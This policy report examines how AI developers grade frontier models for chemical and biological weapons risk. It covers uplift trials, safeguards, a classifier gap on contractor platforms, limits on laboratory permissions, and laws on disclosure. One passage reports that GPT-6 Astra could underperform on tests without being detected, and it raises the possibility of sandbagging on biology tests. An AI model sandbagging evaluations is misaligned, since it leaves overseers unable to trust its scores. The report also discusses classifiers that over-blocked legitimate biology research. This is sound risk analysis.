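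Two trials published in early 2024 compared people who had an AI model with a group that had the internet but no model. RAND had small teams plan a fictional biological attack over seven weeks, and OpenAI gave biologists and students written tasks about biological threats. Two later trials used the same comparison. Anthropic ran a plan-writing trial in 2025 before it released Claude Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-based study, found a fourfold gain in accuracy.

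| Trial | Participants | What the testers scored | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Teams of three | Feasibility of a written plan | Not statistically significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | Accuracy, out of 10 | Up 0.88 for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither statistically significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups without specialist expertise | Quality of a written plan | 63% against 25% |
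| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Accuracy on eight sets of biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |

The rise from the first two trials to the last two is probably due at least partly to better models. GPT-4, which OpenAI tested in 2024, is far behind today's models. But the trials used different people, tasks and scoring rules, so the table does not measure progress. Amazon's later study of written plans also does not fit a simple upward trend, because it confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

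The largest figure in the table is also based on the fewest participants. Ten of the 57 novices had backgrounds such as English and philosophy, and they took several written and multiple-choice tests over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and they typically did one longer task each. A few unusually good or bad participants could therefore have changed the results of some tests substantially.

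The tasks included the VCT and similar question sets, which AI models already answer well on their own, so a participant could do well by passing on the model's answer. That is real uplift on a written test, but it may not carry over to hands-on work.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the trial of 153 novices that Chan and colleagues cite. The trial is the largest public one of its kind. The few earlier laboratory studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

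The trial ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Random assignment gave 77 of them the internet and access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. All participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods. They worked alone on five tasks that together served as a harmless stand-in for a longer virology project, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

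The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the interval implies a rate with AI of 1.6% to 17%. The results are therefore compatible with AI hindering people or helping them considerably.

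The result is so uncertain because the tasks were much harder than the team expected. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that there is no difference.

The results showed signs of a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. When the team broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it carries less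 weight than the main comparison.

The way people used the models may explain part of the gap between test scores and laboratory results. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. On the one task where the team compared them, heavy users did no better than light users. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the summer, the AI group lost some faith in the models, while the group without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

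The trial was easier than a real weapons project in that participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one finished product. It was harder in that a determined person might have more than eight weeks, outside help and a better model. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as an estimate of the worst case. A similar trial with late-2026 models and tasks that more beginners can finish would be more useful for grading than another question set.

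### How evidence became a grade

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections without having established that the model needed them. The threshold at the time was similar to today's CB-1. In the plan-writing trial, people with Opus 4 had scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out the higher level for its earlier models but decided it could not for this one. It described the step as precautionary and provisional.

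**ChatGPT agent, July 2025.** Two months later, OpenAI also treated this system as High without definitive evidence. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and the agent was slightly better. All the models compared scored below the median expert on one set of laboratory questions but beat an expert at the 80th percentile on another. OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold.

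The case for erring on the high side can be put as a simple rule. Let *q* be the chance that a model really belongs in the higher tier, *L* the cost of wrongly leaving it in the lower one, and *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. The higher grade is the better choice when

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

If a missed danger does ten times as much harm as needless safeguards, the developer should choose the higher tier whenever *q* is above about 9%. Nobody knows the true ratio, but for weapons that could kill thousands of people it is probably much greater than ten. But outsiders learn little from a precautionary grade about what the model can do. Such a grade may also weaken the developer's incentive to pay for an expensive trial, since the safeguards will be in place whatever the result.

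When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, it was already treating several of its models as having reached CB-1, so the open question was whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2. Anthropic used automated tests and human specialists to judge whether the model could replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. It concluded that the model could not, mainly because it fell short in strategic judgement, original ideas and well-calibrated technical advice.

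Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but thought the testing was too shallow for stronger models. By their count, the decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Even if none of the three had seen serious help, up to 63% of similar experts might still have seen some, at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten experts, the figure would be 26%.

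The reviewers also objected to one of the automated tests, a task in designing genetic sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and up to one million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), which would cost a customer about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Their concern is reasonable because models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, although comparing wages with token prices is crude. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing scores at several token limits, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) did for different levels of effort.

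The reviewers' last complaint was that Anthropic had let outsiders examine a near-final version for other dangers, such as autonomous behaviour, but had disclosed no such check for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. Its conclusion is still probably right, since even the reviewers accept it, but a grade that depends on so few people's opinions will be harder to defend when a model comes closer to the threshold.

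**GPT-6.2, November 2026.** OpenAI rated both versions of this model, Astra and the cheaper Sol, as High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that they "meet" the threshold. In July OpenAI had written only that it was "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High. OpenAI used the firmer wording even though, as Mowshowitz notes, scores on the biological tests for High fell slightly and those on the tests for Critical improved only slightly.

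The decision not to rate GPT-6.2 as Critical in biology is the less certain half of the grade. It matches the two pandemic experts' verdict and SecureBio's finding of no step change. But OpenAI's thresholds for Critical were still preliminary in September, and the simulated laboratory test has no threshold. Mowshowitz doubts that the models are Critical but isn't confident that they aren't, partly because they could be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to. There is no published evidence that either model did so on the biological tests, but the finding makes a low score less reassuring than it used to be.

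### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

All four decisions covered chemistry as well as biology, but nearly all the published evidence behind them is biological. OpenAI still appears to use biological tests as a proxy for the joint category. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the section on biological and chemical capabilities has headings for tests of High and Critical "biological capabilities" but no equivalent for chemistry. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life sciences research, lists eight tests in the joint category, none named for chemistry. It lists medicinal chemistry among the tests of beneficial ability instead.

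Other developers also combine the two fields. Meta tested its coding model for both kinds of risk "with a focus on risks related to biological agents", and only one of its question sets has chemistry in its name. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) groups biological and chemical risks together as one of its seven risk areas.

OpenAI's stated reason for focusing its tests on biology is that biological threats could do greater harm, but there are also practical arguments for it. Many of the relevant skills are general, such as reading technical papers, planning experiments and working out why one failed, so a model that is good at them in biology is likely to be good at them in chemistry. Specialists who can write safe but informative tests are scarce. And once a model is rated High on biological evidence, High safeguards apply to the whole biological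 and chemical category, so a separate chemical test would not change the tier.

That last argument does not apply to a model that is weak in biology but strong in chemistry, perhaps because its developer trained it for chemical research. Chemistry also requires some different skills, such as predicting how molecules will react and how a process will behave at a larger scale, which questions about viruses and cells do not test.

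The gap is more serious at the Critical tier, where a High grade based on biology does not protect against a mistake. A model could qualify as Critical by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new chemical agent, but the tests OpenAI has described for this tier all concern biology. Anthropic did ask three people about chemical weapons. Among the uplift trials, Amazon's included chemistry but scored only written plans, and Hong and colleagues' tasks were all biological.

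OpenAI could narrow the gap by extending to chemistry a test it already uses in biology, which asks models to predict unpublished results. Automated laboratories run thousands of harmless reactions that could supply those results. The test would cost little compared with a trial of novices, and it would at least identify a model that had become much better at chemistry than at biology.

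## Choosing safeguards for each tier

A higher risk rating adds to the developer's duties but doesn't change the model itself. When OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High, for example, it activated that tier's safeguards. A user may notice only that the new model refuses a question the old one answered, passes it to a weaker model or asks for proof of identity. The developer has to build and tune filters, pay staff to read the alerts, guard the model more closely and sometimes delay its release.

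GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* sorts current practice into model, deployment and governance levels. Developers shape the model by filtering its training data and then training it further. They control its deployment through monitoring and access rules. Governance includes testing before release, which informs the choice of the other safeguards.

### What each safeguard protects against

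| Safeguard | Main protection | If anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Keeps hazardous knowledge out of the model | Mostly lasts |
| Refusal training | Stops the model answering harmful requests | Others can remove it |
| Input and output classifiers | Catch harmful requests and answers that the model lets through | Work only if the new operator runs them |
| Account monitoring | Finds patterns across many requests | The developer has no accounts to watch |
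| Identity checks | Give the developer a person and an institution to hold responsible | The developer cannot require them |
| Security of model weights | Prevents theft of the model | No longer applies |
| Limits on laboratory tools | Stop the model acting on equipment without permission | The equipment's owner can still impose them |

Good experimental evidence supports filtering training data, though it comes from small models. In 2025 a team from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute trained models with and without text on dual-use biology. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also withstood far more retraining aimed at teaching them the hazardous material than models whose safeguards the team had added after training. A stronger model might infer some of what a filter removes. Filtering also affects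 every user, so even a vaccine researcher who passes every identity check gets a model that was not trained on dual-use biology.

Refusal training can weaken from one version to the next. SecureBio gave an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra a set of clearly harmful biosecurity tasks with its outer classifiers off, and the model refused 2.1% of the requests. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had blocked every request throughout, because the classifiers blocked the requests that the model didn't refuse.

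SecureBio wants both layers, partly because a developer may switch classifiers off for trusted users. If each layer misses 5% of harmful requests and the misses are independent, 0.25% get past both. The second layer adds nothing if both miss the same requests, so a developer needs to test them together as well as separately.

A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of simulated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computing use by about 24%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, instead of refusing it.

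Account monitoring can catch misuse that a check on a single message misses. The five biology cases described earlier come from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. They are evidence that monitoring finds some long-running projects. Nobody knows how many it misses, and it often detects a project only after the model has given some help.

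Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for protecting model weights once a model reaches its Critical level for CBRN weapons. This builds on the second level of a RAND scale and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and a response team on duty at all hours. Google reasons that a stolen model could do great damage because some CBRN threats are hard to defend against. It does not recommend stricter security because the people who would gain the most uplift are unlikely to be skilled thieves. This reasoning does not account for a skilled thief who sells or publishes the weights, which would let less skilled people use them too.

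### From safeguards to a safety case

Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a Critical level before its next full assessment. A model that crosses one gets a closer look and a response plan. For models that reach the Tracked or Critical level, the process before an outside release runs as follows:

1. Staff choose and improve a set of safeguards, which may include further safety training, monitoring, user verification and rewards for people who report flaws.
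2. They test the safeguards and estimate the residual risk.
3. If the model has reached the Critical level, they add a safety case.
4. An internal governance body decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. Google releases the model only if the answer is yes.
5. After release, incidents and other new evidence can reopen the assessment, and any material change to the safety case goes back to the governance body.

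The estimate in step 2 can take into account how well the safeguards work, how likely and harmful misuse or a failed safeguard would be, how widely Google will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. In the earlier example, safeguards left a residual uplift of 0.2 percentage points. The governance body might accept that for a private trial with a hundred known testers but reject it for a public release to millions.

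Google gives no figure for an acceptable risk and admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A number would look more precise than it was. But without one, two governance bodies could both follow the framework and still reach opposite decisions on the same safety case.

For misuse risks, Google requires the test of residual risk only for outside releases, not for internal use or further development, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff.

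### Counting only the added risk

Under the fourth factor, Google can treat a similar public model with weaker safeguards as a reason to release its own model, which is then "less likely to materially increase risk". A similar clause can allow looser security for a model's weights, because securing one model tightly achieves less when an equivalent is poorly secured.

The case for considering what other models already provide follows from the definition of uplift. Withholding help that is available elsewhere barely changes a wrongdoer's chance of success, but it slows chemists doing useful work. A rule that ignored other models would also penalise careful developers, whose users could leave for a competitor with weaker filters. The argument is strongest when the other model can already be downloaded by anyone, because nobody can then withdraw it.

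The objection to comparing each release with the best model available is that each release can be used to justify the next. If every developer accepts an increase of up to 0.2 percentage points, ten releases could raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%, even if a governance body would have rejected a 2-point increase in a single release. Two companies could also take turns citing each other's weak safeguards, lowering the standard slightly each time.

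Similar models may fail on different requests. If two models each answer 10% of harmful requests and fail independently, at least one of them will answer 19%. A second model can therefore add risk even when it is no more capable than the first.

Google's framework limits the problem by measuring uplift against a world without generative AI when assigning a tier. A model therefore stays at the Critical level however many rivals match it, and it still needs a safety case. Google considers other models only in the final judgement. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause with stricter conditions. OpenAI may lower its requirements after a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only if this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, so two companies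 cannot both use such a clause by citing each other.

Added risk works well for comparing two ways of releasing one model, but poorly for deciding how much risk a whole industry may create. A developer that uses it should name the comparison model, keep a running total of added risk against a fixed baseline, and limit both the total and each increase.

### Trusted access and GPT-Rosalind-6

Trusted access gives wider permissions to users whose identity and purpose a developer has checked. OpenAI offers its GPT-Rosalind models this way. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the series as a tool for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine (turning laboratory findings into treatments). The most recent model is GPT-Rosalind-6, whose safety document came out on 30 October 2026. OpenAI tested it for beneficial ability in medicinal chemistry, genomics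 and applied research, as well as for dangerous capability.

Access to the GPT‑Rosalind series goes mainly to organisations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use the series since 11 September and get each new model on release. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access in October for eligible academic laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* introduced an earlier scheme in May for vetted developers and US government partners who work on biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness.

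OpenAI considers the institution as well as the scientist when granting access. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI limited the June version to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with beneficial projects and strong security and governance. In its broader *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions with service agreements, OpenAI also considers biosafety controls and the intended use.

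Approved users still face some blocks. Under the special access programme, models give them more detailed answers in dual-use areas but withhold some material. GPT-Rosalind-6 likewise has biological and chemical safeguards in addition to its access rules. The blocks that remain after approval could reasonably be limited to the narrow set of catastrophic topics in BioTIER.

The harm of turning scientists away is easy to underestimate, because nobody files an incident report when a medicine is delayed. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the 7 August update cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education.

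The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Such a filter can hinder useful research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme that gives life science professionals more permissive safeguards on several other Claude models.

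Misplaced trust can do far more harm, and credentials offer limited protection against it. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the people in Anthropic's five biology cases were scientists.

A rough calculation helps weigh the two costs. Suppose each approved person's access is worth $10,000 a year to science. If the worst misuse of a topic would cause $10 million of damage, approving someone is worthwhile as long as their chance of causing it is below 1 in 1,000 a year, which careful vetting might achieve. If the damage would be $100 billion, the chance must be below 1 in 10 million a year, and no interview or institutional letter can establish that.

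Trusted access suits most toxicology and drug design, where refusing legitimate scientists probably does more harm than trusting them. Developers should limit what even approved users can get on the few subjects that could lead to a pandemic. Permissions could also match the project, so that a team working on heart drugs gets help with toxicity but no extra help with viruses.

### Eleven months without classifiers

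Safeguards protect only the platforms they run on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on 14 August 2026. The company first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not cover the platforms where contractors rate and test its models.

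About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors had no screening that could stop even the kind of person covered by CB-1, Anthropic's lower tier. The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody received an alert and there was no list of suspicious conversations.

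Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the users had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine for every million exchanges. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing, leaving 62. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the safety-testing transcripts. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

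The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The evidence supports this, but the review relied on one model to recognise dangerous conversations, and people read only 92 of the 1,197 it flagged. The sample of safety-testing transcripts was also small. Even if all 30 were harmless, up to about 9% of the transcripts in that group could still have been concerning, at 95% confidence.

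Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company now rates the risk its models posed at that time as "low", where it had originally published "very low". It also believes that other, similar problems are now more likely to exist without its knowledge. (The August report separately raised the estimate for harm from misaligned models from very low to low, because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

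Another failure on the same platforms came to light in April, when an outsider warned Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key to models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any model weights. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) found some of the disclosures alarming but had expected mistakes at least as bad.

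The episode is a reason to doubt frameworks that reserve their strictest review for outside releases. Contractors fall between staff and the public, and 50,000 of them outnumber the customers of many commercial products. The episode also shows why blocking and logging should not depend on the same setting. If logging had continued, Anthropic could have found the gap much sooner from its own records.

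### What lasts after an open release

Most safeguards run on the developer's own computers, so they don't protect copies of a model that other people download and run themselves. Google acknowledges that releasing a model's weights may also let people remove safeguards trained into it. A developer can correct a mistake in a hosted model for every user within hours, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

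Filtering the training data therefore matters more for open models. OpenAI filtered some hazardous CBRN material from the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers retrained a copy to be as capable of harm as they could make it. The copy stayed below the High threshold, and OpenAI published the weights. Testing a retrained copy is better than assuming, as Meta did, that a wrongdoer would lack the skill to retrain a model, although the test cannot cover techniques invented later.

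Filtering training data also suits specialised design models, which cannot refuse a request. When the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its open DNA model Evo 2, it left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals and plants, so the model did poorly on those viruses. This made the model somewhat less useful for vaccine research, but the protection does not depend on who is using it.

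Google's framework allows an open release of a model that has reached a Critical level if Google judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The benefits can be large, since a university can study an open model closely, run it cheaply and keep patient data on its own computers. But the benefits have to outweigh the risks for as long as copies of the model exist. A developer should grade an open model by what skilled people could modify it to do over several years, and could offer it as a hosted service first to learn how people use it.

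### Permission to act in a laboratory

In an automated laboratory, a model's ability is what it could do with the equipment, and its permissions are what the laboratory lets it do. GPT-6.2 Astra's performance in the simulated laboratory project that Turner describes is evidence of its ability but does not settle what a real laboratory should allow. A laboratory can give a highly capable model narrow permissions, and should also restrict a weak one, which may damage equipment or misread a result.

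The ladder of permissions below is illustrative:

| Permission | What the model may do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Suggest experiments | Plans and runs all the work |
| Simulate | Try a plan on virtual equipment | Decides whether to take it further |
| Submit | Send a plan to the laboratory | Approves it before anything starts |
| Run within limits | Carry out approved types of work | Sets the limits and handles exceptions |

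Requiring a person to approve every action fails at the speed of these systems. In the project with GPT-5.4 and Molecule.one, approving all 10,080 reactions at one minute each would have taken a week without a break, and an exhausted reviewer would soon have approved everything. The chemists reviewed proposals and plans instead.

An approved plan can list the permitted materials and the maximum amount of each, and the laboratory's software can block anything outside those limits until a person has reviewed it. This applies the weapons treaties' test of purpose, type and quantity to a machine. Because equipment can measure amounts but not intentions, these limits are also easier to enforce than a rule about conversations.

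These limits have to be outside the model's control. An instruction not to use an instrument depends on the model following it, whereas an instrument that requires an approved key does not. OpenAI applied a similar idea when it limited the internet access of ChatGPT agent's tool for running code. The laboratory should also keep its log in a separate system, so that one wrong setting cannot remove both the limits and the log, as one did on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

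A laboratory can restrict only its own equipment. If it rejects a dangerous plan, someone could still take the text to a place with fewer rules. Permissions reduce the risk from a model's actions, but reducing the risk from the information it provides requires filtering, refusals and classifiers.

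## Disclosing, checking and revising a grade

Outsiders know about the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers because the company disclosed it, as The Next Web reported. A developer that grades its own models holds nearly all the evidence that could show that a grade is wrong. Laws now require the largest developers to publish some of this evidence, but they mostly leave the choice of tiers to the company.

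### Who sees a grade and who can challenge it

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that competitors' models create anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it.

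At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and can choose who receives the report in case it concerns the officer. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, but a board committee can review their decision and the board can reverse it.

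Outside review is less certain, because Anthropic must arrange it only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines by the ability to automate AI research. A model could therefore reach CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, without triggering the requirement. Anthropic said in a securities filing in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, so its next heavily redacted report may need outside review. The trust can also ask for a review. It had not done so for the August report, and Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thought it should next time.

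A grade can also go out of date between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in mid-August, described the situation as of 15 July. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, it must publish a separate analysis without waiting for the next report. For models used only inside the company, the equivalent rule covers misalignment and automated research but not chemical or biological weapons.

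### What the law requires

| Law | In force | Main duties of a large developer | Safety standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; under the Code, send a framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office | Partly |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No |
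| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | No, but it adds an outside check |

California's law requires a developer to describe its thresholds and keep its commitments, but does not set the thresholds. A company could be fined for ignoring its own test results, but probably not for setting its top tier too high for any model to reach, as long as it said so openly. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have barred releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law follows California's approach.

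Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones, because a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to test every model for chemical uplift before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. A clear case would resemble xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025, before the law took effect, without the published test results its framework had promised.

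The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. Companies may sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Every signatory must assess four categories of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signatories must also define risk tiers, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Each company still proposes its own test of acceptability, but the European Commission can now evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale.

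The penalties differ too. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York.

The Illinois audits could matter most for grading. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the state's law as the first in the US to require such audits. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its procedure would miss a badly chosen threshold. Anthropic already pays for such a review about once a year, and its policy limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

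### A useful public record

Readers should be able to tell from the public record how a developer reached its grade and what would change it. The entries below are for an invented model.

| Item | Example of a useful entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version released on 3 March; outside testers had one from 20 February |
| Threshold | The exact wording, the policy version and the tools used as a baseline |
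| Tests | 70% with refusals counted as wrong, 85% with them left out, against a threshold of 80% |
| Uncertainty | Six of nine experts placed it below the threshold; only one of the nine was a chemist |
| Safeguards | Classifiers on every public platform, but not yet on one used by contractors |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive approved the grade on 1 March; one adviser dissented |
| Outside review | A named reviewer saw the full evidence for three weeks and disagreed about chemistry |

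The version matters because models keep changing until release. SecureBio saw refusals rise sharply between two early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, and a record that named only "GPT-6.2 Astra" could refer to either.

The entry on uncertainty should also record whether the model has reached the threshold or the developer is only treating it as if it had. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models were in a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risk. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Slower laboratory trials had not resolved the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time the results came in. "Unresolved, with the higher tier's safeguards in place" is an acceptable grade and more informative than "High" alone.

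### Evidence that has to stay secret

Some of the evidence would be dangerous to publish, such as the questions a model answered correctly about a pathogen. Most of what a reader needs is safer to publish, since the number of questions, the score, the threshold and the extent of disagreement among experts reveal little. Where an exact figure would reveal too much, a developer can publish a range, as governments do when they declare a chemical plant's output to the OPCW.

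A trusted reviewer can check the rest. Anthropic's policy describes how this would work:

1. The company chooses a reviewer with experience of dangerous-capability tests and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust approves the choice.
2. The reviewer receives the report with nothing removed except what the law requires or what Anthropic must withhold to protect its legal rights.
3. Within 30 days, the reviewer is asked to comment publicly on the evidence, the reasoning and any disagreements.
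4. The reviewer also judges the redactions, and in particular whether anything hidden from the public bears on those disagreements.

The last step is the most valuable because a reader who learns that a reviewer disagreed about chemistry, and that the reason was redacted, knows where to be cautious without learning anything hazardous. Anthropic must also disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a short reason for each.

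Since July 2026 the company has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each part goes to at least one of them. This makes it easier to find qualified people and limits how many know the most sensitive details. But residual risk depends on both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, so a biologist who sees only the test results cannot judge the grade. At least one reviewer should see the evidence on both. Export law may further narrow the choice of reviewers by restricting what foreign experts can see.

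### How outsiders have rated the frameworks

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which a team at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The analysis group includes thresholds and how much risk a company will accept.

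| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation | Capability thresholds defined in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 25% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% | not given |
| Best practice on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% | not given |

Developers scored much lower on numerical thresholds, with eight of the 12 getting 10% or less. None stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, or set a firm numerical target for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get past a filter. A developer may therefore state precisely when a model needs protection without saying how good the protection has to be.

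The scores measure what the documents promise, so companies get no credit for excellent practices left out of their frameworks and lose no points for breaking detailed promises. The team also scored whether a threshold existed, not whether it was in the right place. The team discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which rates wider safety practice, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Some of the scores are also out of date. The team rated a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, and marked Google down for having a single level, but it now has two. The scores for individual criteria are more useful than the ranking because each comes with a quotation and a suggested improvement that anyone can check against the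 current text.

All 12 developers scored zero on one of those criteria, a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic's current policy comes close to that promise, since it lets reviewers publish anything that is not confidential.

### Anthropic's revised threshold

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could significantly help expert-backed teams. Since 26 May 2026 it has covered only models that can replace the scarce experts such teams lack. Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". The July version of the policy kept the new wording, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December.

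A good argument for the change is that if only a few hundred people in the world can design a novel weapon, and hardly any of them want to, their scarcity protects everyone else. A model that replaced them would let many more groups make a serious attempt, raising both *n* and *p₁* in the formula for added risk. A model that only saved a specialist some time would not remove this protection.

Mowshowitz accepted substitution as a reasonable main scenario but objected that the new wording covers no other way a model could help. If a model raises the chance of success from 2% to 6% for a team that already has a leading specialist, the risk from that team triples. The old wording would probably have counted this as significant help, but under the new wording the model stays below the threshold because it has replaced nobody.

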